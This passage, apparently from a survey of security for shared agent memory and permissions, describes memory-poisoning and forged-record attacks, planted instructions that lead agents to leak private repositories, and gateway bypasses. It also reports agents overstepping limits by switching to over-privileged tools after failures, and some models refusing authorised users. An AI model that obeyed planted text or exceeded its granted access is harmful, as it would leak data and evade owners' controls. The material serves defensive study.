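| Graphiti | 100% | 4% | 30% | 37% |

In every system, the poison affected more runs in later sessions than in the first. A test that stopped after the first session would have made Graphiti look nearly safe. The last column is evidence for Ge's feedback loop, and it means deleting the original entry would often leave behind copies that still work.

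A fuller memory gave some protection. In longer runs that mixed four types of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent using Letta followed the poison immediately in 10% of runs but never in a later task. In 45% of runs with Memora, the agent still followed it in at least one later task.

Neither experiment had several parties sharing one store. Dash and colleagues excluded that case, and Yang and colleagues followed one agent at a time. Experimental evidence in the wider field also comes mostly from single agents, according to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies. The rates above are therefore only a rough guide to shared stores, where more agents would read each entry.

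### Data that poses as a trusted field

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why recording who wrote each entry and giving the model this information isn't enough. An email program returns messages as structured records, with a sender field that the program fills in and a body that the sender writes. The attacker writes a body that contains what looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a different sender. Ordinary software still treats this as one email, but the model may interpret it as two, the second apparently from a colleague.

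The forgery can work even when its formatting is wrong. GPT-5.2 accepted fakes that had a dollar sign in place of a quotation mark 39% of the time, although software that reads the format would reject them.

In a simulated office, forgeries succeeded 49% of the time against GPT-5.2, while planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time. An input filter flagged 326 of 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 forgeries. Only strict tracking, in which labels follow data through computation, stopped them all, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

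The supplier could use the same trick to make one delivery note look like two, with the second apparently written by the warehouse. The model could then mistake who wrote the text, even though the store had recorded the right author. So software outside the model should read the author field and decide what the entry may be used for.

### Who may write, and who may read

The simplest defence is to grant write access separately from read access. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace with three roles. Owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can read and add their own data but can't change the shared original. Edits happen in a draft, so they don't affect the published version. Rules like these stop the supplier from altering specifications (and would have stopped the table-copying attack in OMNI-LEAK), but they don't stop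 an agent that is allowed to add notes from adding a false one.

Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, has more detailed rules for several users and agents. *AIM* (2026) summarises it as a graph that links users to the agents they may use, combined with a private and a shared tier of memory. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, built an adapted version for comparison, which works as follows:

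1. The software puts each record in the private or the shared tier, according to its permissions.
2. If a record is restricted or revoked, messages derived from it inherit that status.
3. When an agent searches, the software checks the current access list before it returns the five best matches, so a change to the list applies from the next search.

These rules govern who may see a record, so a false record can satisfy all of them. In Wang and colleagues' test, agents carried out the harmful action in 33% of poisoning cases with an adapted version of Collaborative Memory and in 34% with no stored memory. The adaptation was not a complete reproduction, but the software could not detect a wrong delivery count from any list of permitted readers.

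### A holding area for outside contributions

A store can also keep outside contributions separate until they are accepted. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes this for agent memory. New entries start as candidates, and software outside the model promotes them to trusted memory if they fit a fixed, structured form with little authority. This keeps out free text that could carry instructions, but it also limits what the memory can express. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that choosing which candidates become shared records is a separate problem from access control.

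A delivery note fits easily into a structured form with a part number, a quantity and a date, but a false quantity fits as well as a true one. The holding area helps with false facts only if promotion requires a check against something the supplier doesn't control, such as the warehouse count.

### Trust scores for writers

If nobody can check every entry, software can still track how trustworthy each agent is. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) stores with each entry the agent that created it, the protocol it arrived through, that agent's trust score at the time, and any later changes. The score falls when an agent contradicts existing entries, writes in unusual bursts or has its content flagged. An agent whose score is below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

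In Bhardwaj's tests, an agent's score is α/(α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. The score starts at 2/3. An agent that was hostile from the beginning ended at 0.048, while honest agents ended at about 0.95. The harder case was an agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then started writing contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 over the next 100 operations.

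That is just below the cut-off, but it shows little about how much damage is done before the score falls that far. If each hostile write adds the same amount to β and nothing to α, then 1/score rises in equal steps from 1.11 to 4.02. It passes the cut-off, 1/0.3 = 3.33, at about the 77th hostile write. By then the store holds dozens of bad entries, and one was enough to do damage in the experiments above.

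The writer's trust score also falls only if something reveals that an entry is false. If nobody has counted a delivery, nothing contradicts a false note about it, so the score doesn't fall. And when the manufacturer's own agent copies the false figure into a report, the report gets that agent's score as a trusted insider. To catch that, the store has to record each entry's sources.

### MAP-Graph's memory record

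A record of where an entry came from and how it was derived is called its provenance. Wang and colleagues' MAP-Graph system stores provenance in seven fields for each entry. The table shows these fields for an invented stock report.

| Field | Meaning | Stock report |
|---|---|---|
| id | identifier | report 112 |
| c | content | "620 brackets in stock, enough until March" |
| o | agent that owns the entry | the manufacturer's stock agent |
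| v | visibility | shared |
| d | sources and parent entries | delivery notes 501 to 550 |
| ℓ | trust label (optional) | none |
| η | other metadata | task, step and permitted readers |

The field d matters most here because it links the report to the supplier's note, even though the text doesn't mention the supplier. When an agent writes an entry, the software fills in d with the entries the agent retrieved and the sources it could see. Only those who may read all of the new entry's sources may read the entry. If nobody may read them all, only the writer may read it. If the sources have no reader lists, every agent on the task may read it, which is a risky default when some of the agents belong to outsiders.

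MAP-Graph then computes a trust value for each entry by multiplying six factors and capping the result at 1:

ρ = S × I × F × P × V × A

- S is the lowest trust value among the original sources, or 0.80 if none is recorded.
- I starts at 1. It shrinks to 0.25 if anything in the entry's ancestry is untrusted or poisoned, to 0.45 if anything is private and to 0.15 if anything is revoked, and these penalties multiply.
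- F falls a little with each rewriting or summary.
- P is 1 if the requesting agent may read the entry and 0 otherwise.
- V rises slightly, to at most 1.2, with each highly trusted ancestor.
- A is the reliability of the writer, normally 0.95.

Before an agent acts, a gate compares the trust of the supporting entries with a threshold of 0.30 for giving an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. It also blocks a high-risk action if any supporting entry has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

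On 2,700 synthetic tasks, MAP-Graph allowed a forbidden action in 1.5% of cases, compared with 21% for the next best system. It allowed none in the 450 poisoning cases. Attacks succeeded in 35% of those cases without the gate but still never succeeded without the trust calculation, so the gate did more to prevent poisoning. The sources to distrust were already labelled in the benchmark. The poisoning result therefore shows that MAP-Graph can follow a warning label through several summaries, but the benchmark didn't test whether it can detect a false source that has no label.

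*MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) adds protection for the record itself. Each principal signs its entries cryptographically, so nobody can change the recorded author undetected, and the system estimates how strongly each retrieved entry influenced a new one. Its gate refuses sensitive actions whose justification traces back to an external source. MemLineage was the only one of three defences to stop all three types of attack in a test that isolated these mechanisms.

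### A false delivery note, from start to finish

Suppose the supplier delivers 40 brackets and its agent files a note for 400.

1. The internal agent compares the note with the specification. The part number is right, so it marks the note as reconciled.
2. A stock agent adds up the recent notes and writes the report in the table above.
3. A purchasing agent reads the report and concludes that the manufacturer doesn't need a second source of brackets. It removes a rival supplier from the approved-supplier list, which is part of its job.
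4. It emails the rival to cancel an open order.

Each agent stayed within its rights, and the purchasing agent never saw the note.

MAP-Graph's gate might or might not have prevented this. If the manufacturer gives the supplier's notes a trust value of 0.8 and the penalty for summarizing is 0.13, the report scores 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.66. That is enough for an answer but too low for a high-risk action such as changing the list. However, the gate compares the threshold with the most trusted supporting entry, so the change would go through if the purchasing agent also retrieved one of the manufacturer's own records with a score of 0.95. Labelling all outside notes as untrusted would prevent this, because the blocking rule would then apply. The manufacturer's staff would have to approve such changes, which seems reasonable because the list rarely changes.

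Now suppose that the warehouse counts the brackets a week later and the manufacturer revokes the note. In MAP-Graph, revocation immediately updates entries that cite the note directly, such as the report, whose score drops to 0.66 × 0.15 = 0.10. The system notices more distant descendants when it next evaluates them. It marks affected entries and keeps them for audit, but it doesn't repair them or reverse actions that agents have already taken. The manufacturer still has to do the following:

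| Item | What to do | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery note | Mark as revoked and keep as evidence | Yes |
| "Reconciled" mark | Withdraw and check the delivery again | Yes |
| Stock report | Withdraw and recalculate from the other notes | Yes, if those notes still exist |
| Approved-supplier list | Restore the rival's entry, without undoing unrelated changes made since | Yes, if the store keeps earlier versions |
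| Copies in agents' memories | Find and withdraw each one | Only where the store recorded the derivation |
| Cancellation email | Send a correction | No |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The manufacturer needs to trace the note's influence to find the rival's removal from the list, and then check what supports the removal to decide whether to reverse it. If the rival had also failed a safety inspection, the removal might stand.

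Records of which notes influenced an entry are never exact. MAP-Graph lists everything the writing agent could see, so revoking a note will also flag some entries that never used it. MemLineage keeps only links above a certain strength, so it flags fewer unaffected entries but may miss a weak link that mattered.

Few systems offer this sort of repair. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with persistent state and reported that rollback was the rarest capability. *GateMem* (2026), which tests memory shared by several principals, found that systems had difficulty being useful while also respecting access limits and honouring deletion requests.

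A rollback can't undo actions outside the store. The rival has already read the cancellation email and may have sold its brackets to someone else, and the factory may have run out in the meantime. Ding and colleagues recommend keeping such outside commitments traceable to the records that authorised them, so the manufacturer at least knows whom to contact. It would be easier to delay the email until someone has counted the brackets.

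## How much access should each agent have?

Nobody can unsend the cancellation email, so the manufacturer has good reason to limit what its agents can do before anything goes wrong. The obvious starting point is least privilege, which for agents means giving each one only the minimum capabilities its current task and context require. Because an agent's task changes from one request to the next, its capabilities should change too, rather than follow a fixed list of permissions. Any increase needs explicit authorisation and shouldn't come automatically from broad permissions assigned at deployment.

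For a knowledge base, this comes down to four choices. The table shows them for the internal agent, whose task is to reconcile deliveries.

| Choice | Broad default | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Which records? | The whole store | This week's delivery notes and the specifications of the parts they list |
| Which operations? | Read and write | Read both, and change only the "reconciled" mark |
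| For which task? | Anything a user asks | Reconciling deliveries |
| For how long? | Until someone revokes the access | Until the agent finishes this week's notes |

Surapani and colleagues would also check whether each operation returns more data to the model than the agent needs. An agent that needs a bracket's tolerance, for example, doesn't need the full specification. They would also check whether an agent passes too much access to any helper it calls.

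### Why agents end up with too much

Companies often run agents through a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Someone sets it up once, before anyone knows exactly what people will ask the agent to do. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes the typical result as a fixed set of credentials that covers every tool the role might need and stays with the agent during every task. Companies also have an incentive to grant too many rights, because an agent with too few fails and draws complaints, while unused rights cause no trouble until an attacker finds them.

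*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two figures on excess permissions. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. These figures aren't specific to AI agents, but agents often run on the same kinds of account.

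One example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, so people tend to issue the broad token.

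Checking every operation doesn't limit how long an agent keeps its access. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorisation of each call from least privilege over the whole life of an agent's access. A service account can be authorised for every call it makes and still violate least privilege, because it keeps its rights overnight and between tasks.

### Searching only what the caller may read

In permission-aware retrieval, the software that searches the knowledge base accounts for who is asking. It can do this before the search, after the search, or after the model has written an answer.

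Filtering before the search is the safest option. Each passage is labeled with who may read it, and the search considers only passages the caller may read. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two alternatives: keeping a separate index for each group of readers, or putting a gateway in front of the database. The database can also hide rows the caller may not read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, reports a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which hiding rows this way reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

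A filter like this can still leak any record with the wrong label. If an agent summarises the contract prices and saves the summary as a general note, the search will return it to everyone. The survey also reports that some defences for searches over linked records stayed vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. Having a model infer who should see each record does not replace good labels. One such filter was right 85% of the time, and a simple fixed filter outperformed it.

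Filtering after the search means fetching the best matches and then removing those the caller may not read. In a test by Namboothiri that the survey cites, this exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. The forbidden text enters the software that handles the results before it is removed, and a log or cache there may keep a copy. Even if the filter removes all of it, the caller may be able to tell that it exists. Suppose the supplier's agent searches for a competitor's bracket price and the five best matches are all contract prices it may not read. It gets an empty result, while a search for nonsense would return five poor matches, so the supplier can infer that the records exist. The caller also misses any permitted passage that ranked sixth.

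The finished answer is the weakest place to protect a secret, because the model has already read the secret and can paraphrase it. The survey tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. Long word-for-word copying fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The filter prevented copying as intended, but a competitor can use a leaked price however it is worded.

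Output filters are still needed for records that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy allows. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses such records. For example, the internal agent might use a confidential drawing to tell the supplier that a part doesn't fit. The model has to read the drawing, so only a check on the answer can stop it from describing the rest.

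### The agent's rights, the caller's and the task's

Permission-aware retrieval controls reading according to the caller's rights. A more general rule covers every operation and adds the task:

effective rights = agent's own rights ∩ caller's rights ∩ task's rights

The symbol ∩ means that only rights present in all three sets count. This fits Zhou and Zhang's account of a grant, in which a user passes on part of their authority for a task, within limits the organisation sets. In the table below, the purchasing manager may read and write everything, and the task is still to reconcile deliveries.

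| Class of record | Agent's own rights | Effective rights when the manager calls | Effective rights when the supplier's agent calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part specifications | read, write | read | read |
| Delivery notes | read, write | read, write | add |
| Contract prices | read, write | nothing | nothing |
| Approved-supplier list | read, write | nothing | nothing |

Limiting an agent to its caller's rights blocks the supplier's direct request for prices, but not a request that the supplier plants in a note for the manager's agent to read. Limiting the agent to the rights its task needs blocks both, because reconciliation never requires a price.

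That protection depends on someone fixing the task's rights before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. Otherwise, text in a delivery note could lead the agent to conclude that the task includes prices. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents. The software sets the maximum rights for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and helper agents can receive only rights within that limit.

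The last column shows that the internal agent can't do the job when the supplier's agent calls it, because it can't read the delivery notes or mark one as reconciled. The manufacturer could let the supplier's agent trigger a fixed reconciliation job that runs in the manufacturer's name and returns only "received". This is a deliberate exception to the rule, and it is safe only if the supplier can't influence what the job does.

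The agent could still do some damage with the three remaining rights. A false note might lead it to mark a short delivery as complete, and general write access to delivery notes would let it alter a competitor's. Allowing it only to mark this week's notes as "reconciled" would prevent the second problem but not the first.

### Different plans need different rights

So far the task has had a fixed list of rights, but agents choose how to do a task, and some ways require more access than others. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on the plan. If π is a plan, A(π) the permissions it requires and G the permissions in the current grant, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

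A(π) ⊆ G

which means that every permission the plan requires is already in the grant.

The paper gives the example of an agent that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The agent could process the records on the company's own machines, or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Suppose either method would produce a good enough report, and the grant covers reading the approved records, writing a draft and sending the result to the recipient.

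| Permission | In the grant G? | Local plan | Outside-service plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | yes | needs | needs |
| Write a draft | yes | needs | needs |
| Send the report to the recipient | yes | needs | needs |
| Read the broader dataset | no | – | needs |
| Send data to the outside service | no | – | needs |

Only the local plan fits. A system that considered only the other plan could remove every permission that plan didn't use and still grant two that the task never needed. If no plan fits, the agent can ask for a specific addition to the grant, offer a more modest result or ask the user to clarify the request.

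Sometimes no plan is clearly the least privileged. One plan may require sensitive records on a local machine, while another sends less sensitive records to a third party. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the same issue for sets of permissions. A solver can always produce one answer by assigning a number to each permission, but those numbers reflect a judgement about which risk matters more. The owner of the records should make that judgement.

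### MiniScope's search for the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automated the narrower problem of finding the least access for a given plan. Their system uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act on a user's account without the user's password. OAuth groups operations into scopes, such as "read calendar events". MiniScope works as follows:

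1. It reads each service's documentation and works out which scopes allow which operations.
2. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all, where a scope costs more if it allows more operations.
4. The user can allow any new scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
5. Software outside the model checks each call and attaches the user's real credentials only if the granted scopes allow it.

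Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation doesn't always minimise an agent's total access. Suppose a plan needs operations *a* and *b*. One scope allows *a* and *c*, a second allows *b* and *d*, and a third allows *a*, *b* and *e*. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation would grant the first two scopes, which allow four operations in total, but the third scope alone would cover the plan and allow only three. Scopes often overlap in practice. For example, 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

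Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. Proprietary models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. The solver added only 1% to 6% to the running time, so there seems to be little reason to use a model instead. They also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading emails but requested permission to change and delete them.

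MiniScope has limits in a shared store because it covers a single agent and doesn't restrict access within a scope. If a scope allows reading the price table, MiniScope won't stop an agent that should read one supplier's prices from reading another's. Its default weights also treat deleting a record as no worse than reading one, although a developer can change them.

It also relies on the user to refuse bad requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm access for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A person who approves requests that often may also approve one that came from a planted instruction.

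### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose reducing the number of decisions that people have to make. An agent starts with a small baseline of rights and can borrow more, up to an outer limit that its owner sets. Each loan expires automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term for each borrowed right. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

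The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such combination is reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data and being able to send data out or change things in one session. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software blocks the third, whatever the budget. It also records what the agent has read, so giving up access to private data doesn't reset the count.

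In the worked example, an agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because write access to a public repository gives the agent a way to send data out. An agent that reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both rights uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

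In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent reads eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the software refuses both attempts to publish. These numbers come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, so they don't show how well the scheme would work in practice. Still, the example suggests that for a knowledge base, the ban on combinations matters more than the budget, because reading the contract prices takes only one query, which any useful budget would allow.

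### Do agents choose the weaker tool?

The scheme shows its prices to the model in the hope that the model will economise. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose tools without seeing prices. Each of 544 simulated tasks came with six tools that could do the job, three ordinary and three with excessive privileges. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal HR system or by writing directly to the database. The ordinary tools failed on the first call with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

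Six of the 11 models used an excessive tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made this more common, even in models with low rates. GPT-5.2 chose an excessive tool first in only 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to one after a single ordinary tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed. Nobody was attacking these agents, so an unreliable network could be enough to make an agent use its strongest rights.

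Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of excessive tools. In one small model, this training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the use of excessive tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at excessive tool use brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) reran the tasks on eight models and added a privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. The labels reduced premature use of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to over-privileged tools until every ordinary tool had failed once. Adding an instruction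 to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any over-privileged tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Even then, nearly half the tasks ended badly by that measure. Labels are easy to add and worth using, but removing a tool the task doesn't need works every time.

### What an agent can do through other agents

An agent with few rights of its own may still be able to influence others that have more. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to measure this. Draw an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V can read, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective autonomy is then its own rights plus the rights of every agent it can reach by following arrows:

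E(U) = the union of A(V) over U itself and every V reachable from U

Here A(V) is the set of actions that agent V may take. Parisel keeps an arrow only if the actions involved are far enough apart in the organisation, or sensitive enough, to pass a threshold that the security team chooses. The calculation below sets the threshold to zero, so it keeps every arrow.

The false delivery note passed through four agents. Suppose each has only the rights its job requires.

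| Agent | Own rights | Arrows to | Number of own rights | Effective autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent | read specifications, add notes | internal agent, stock agent | 2 | 8 |
| Internal agent | read specifications, read notes, write notes | stock agent | 3 | 7 |
| Stock agent | read notes, write stock report | purchasing agent | 2 | 5 |
| Purchasing agent | read stock report, change supplier list, send email | none | 3 | 3 |

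The supplier's agent holds two rights but can reach all eight in the system, including the right to change the approved-supplier list. A review of each agent's permissions would find nothing wrong, because no agent holds more rights than it needs.

If the stock agent reads the warehouse's own counts instead of delivery notes, both arrows into it disappear. The supplier's agent can then reach only the internal agent, and its effective autonomy falls from eight to four.

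Effective autonomy is a worst case, as Parisel says. An arrow means that one agent might influence another, not that it can give the other orders. The supplier's agent may be able to get a rival removed from the list by giving a false stock figure, but it may have no way to dictate an email for the purchasing agent to send. The internal agent can read every delivery note, but that doesn't mean the supplier can see what the internal agent reads.

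Parisel is more cautious still about messages, and assumes that any two agents that can communicate directly can influence each other. Even if one agent only gives another a task, the reply can contain text that changes what the first agent does next. The OMNI-LEAK experiment supports this, because the database agent's answer carried the attack back to the orchestrator that had questioned it.

Under this assumption, if the four agents passed their work along by direct messages, each could reach all the others. All four would then score eight, and the measure would no longer show which agent to worry about. A company could keep the measure useful by limiting some replies to a fixed form, such as a number or "received", and treating those links as one-way. That would depart from Parisel's rule, and would be reasonable only if software checked the form and a false number couldn't do much harm.

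Raising the threshold also removes arrows, but may remove the wrong ones. Parisel's distance is smaller between resources in the same part of an organisation, so a threshold set to catch links between finance and engineering could miss a chain of agents inside the purchasing department.

### When nobody can define the task in advance

The strongest practical objection to limiting each agent's access is that people use agents because they can't spell out every step. Zhou and Zhang accept that an agent may discover what it needs only after looking at some records. Surapani and colleagues add that dividing a task into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests for more access than the user intended.

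Zhou and Zhang propose granting access in stages. The agent first gets enough access to explore, then looks for a plan that fits within that access, and asks separately for anything more. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, also recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when necessary.

Suppose a delivery note lists a part number that matches no specification. The internal agent might need to know what the supplier agreed to deliver, which only the contract records show. It could request read access to that supplier's entry for ten minutes. The manufacturer wouldn't have to foresee the problem or give the agent permanent access to every contract.

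Staging works only if exploration is safe. An agent that can look through all the prices to decide which one it needs can read them all, so the first stage should offer something less revealing, such as a list of contract numbers without the prices.

The agent also asks for more access just after reading text from an outsider, so the supplier may in effect have written the agent's explanation of why it needs the contract. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts the permission software holds, such as the task, the rights requested and what the agent has already read. A manager who sees "reconciling deliveries; has read supplier notes; wants all contract prices" has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

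Some tasks, such as an open-ended investigation of rising costs, may need broad read access from the start. The manufacturer can then restrict what the agent may do with the information instead. It could let the agent read every contract but keep it away from suppliers' text and give it no way to send anything outside the company.

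## Who should enforce the limits, the model or the software around it?

The manufacturer could enforce its access rules by writing them into the internal agent's instructions and relying on the model to refuse anyone who shouldn't see contract prices. Or it could assume that an outsider may already control the model's output, and have ordinary software check every operation before it happens.

Relying on the model takes little work, because the rules can be a few sentences of plain English, and a model can often recognise a forbidden request however someone words it. But the same model also reads the outsider's text, so Surapani and colleagues don't treat the planning model as a trusted decision-maker. They apply complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which a system checks every access when it happens instead of relying only on a broad credential that the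 agent received at the start.

### Models as gatekeepers

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models apply database permissions. The study used two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles, from full access down to a few non-sensitive tables. The model received a question and the asker's permissions, and had to either write the database query or reply "Access Denied".

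On Spider, GPT-4o mini let through 29% of the questions it should have refused. Adding a second call to the model to check the finished query against the permissions cut that to 14%. On BIRD, the extra check cut the rate from 24% to 5%, but more than a fifth of the refusals were mistaken. Results were worse with longer policies. With the extra check, the model scored 0.90 on BIRD's short policies and 0.69 on its long ones, where 1 means no missed or mistaken refusals.

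The models were small and came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The grading method matters more. Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program to compare the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions, and treated its result as the correct answer. The same program can decide whether to run a query that a model has written, so there is little reason to have another model guess.

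Newer models leak less, but some also refuse authorised users. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models control access to a restricted resource, such as a salary database, in 216 scenarios. The instructions listed the authorised users and told the model to give them everything and refuse everyone else. Simulated users then talked to the model for up to ten rounds. The researchers ran the scenarios with no attack, with false claims of authorisation, with pressure or urgency, and with role-play. In the table, privacy is the percentage of unauthorised users who got nothing, and utility is the percentage of authorised users who got what they asked for.

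| Model | Year of release | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.2 never leaked, but it failed almost four in ten authorised users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came closest to both preventing leaks and serving authorised users. The choice of model mattered much more than the kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score also fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A company that tests its agent with single questions would miss this kind of decline.

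GPT-5.2's perfect score also depended on other users being present. When Yang and colleagues left the model alone with the attacker, it leaked in 32% of conversations. When it was alone with an authorised user, it nearly always served them. So with the same rules, the model was too strict in a group and too lax one-on-one.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) found a similar spread when the risk was a harmful action. The test ran eight scenarios, adapted from the *Agents of Chaos* incidents, five times each on models available in 2026. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous call even once. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three. Opus 4.8 was the most expensive model tested, so more expensive models weren't reliably more cautious.

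### Checking each call

Suppose the internal agent has compared a delivery note with the specification and is ready to mark it as reconciled. An enforcement point would handle this as follows:

1. The model outputs a proposed call to set the "reconciled" mark on note 512. Nothing in the store has changed yet.
2. The enforcement point looks up note 512 and finds that it came from this supplier on Tuesday. It takes the caller and the task from its own records and ignores anything the model has written about them.
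3. It compares the record, the operation and the new value with the policy, which lets a reconciliation job set this one mark on this week's notes.
4. It runs the call, blocks it and returns an error, or holds it until a person decides.

If a planted instruction had led the model to propose a price change, the enforcement point would have blocked it after comparing it with the policy. This check doesn't depend on finding the planted text or knowing why the model proposed the change.

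Many agents run without the middle two steps. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorising a particular use of it. A company might give an agent a refund tool because refunds are part of its job, but that doesn't mean the agent may refund any amount to any account. Checking the format of the account number isn't enough to authorise a refund either, because an attacker's account number has the right format too.

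Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. By default, all three control which tools an agent has but don't check the values in each call against a policy. Developers can add that check themselves. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the merchant's verified list.

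ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and, in a separate test, allowed all ten legitimate calls. Both were small tests of its author's own software. A bug in an early version is at least as instructive, because it shows that enforcement outside the model can be predictable and still wrong. ScopeGate limits the size of payments, but the prototype accepted an amount of "NaN" ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with any limit returns false, so the check for amounts above the limit let the payment through.

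An enforcement point also has to be the only route to sensitive actions. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in file, shell and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never went through the gateway. The strongest remedy in *aiAuthZ* is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway's own machine and attach them only to approved calls, so the agent's other tools have nothing to log in with. When every call went through the gateway, none of the dangerous calls in the eight scenarios succeeded, whichever model made them. That was nearly guaranteed because the policy barred the caller from using those tools, but it means the company no longer depends on having picked the right model.

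### Rules about tools, records and paths

The policy can take several forms. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write it as rules about tools and their arguments, and block any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. Their example runs as follows:

1. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The starting rules allow only a search for that email.
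2. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The drafting model proposes new rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. These add to what the agent may do, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the drafting model limits the Slack rule to that one recipient. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

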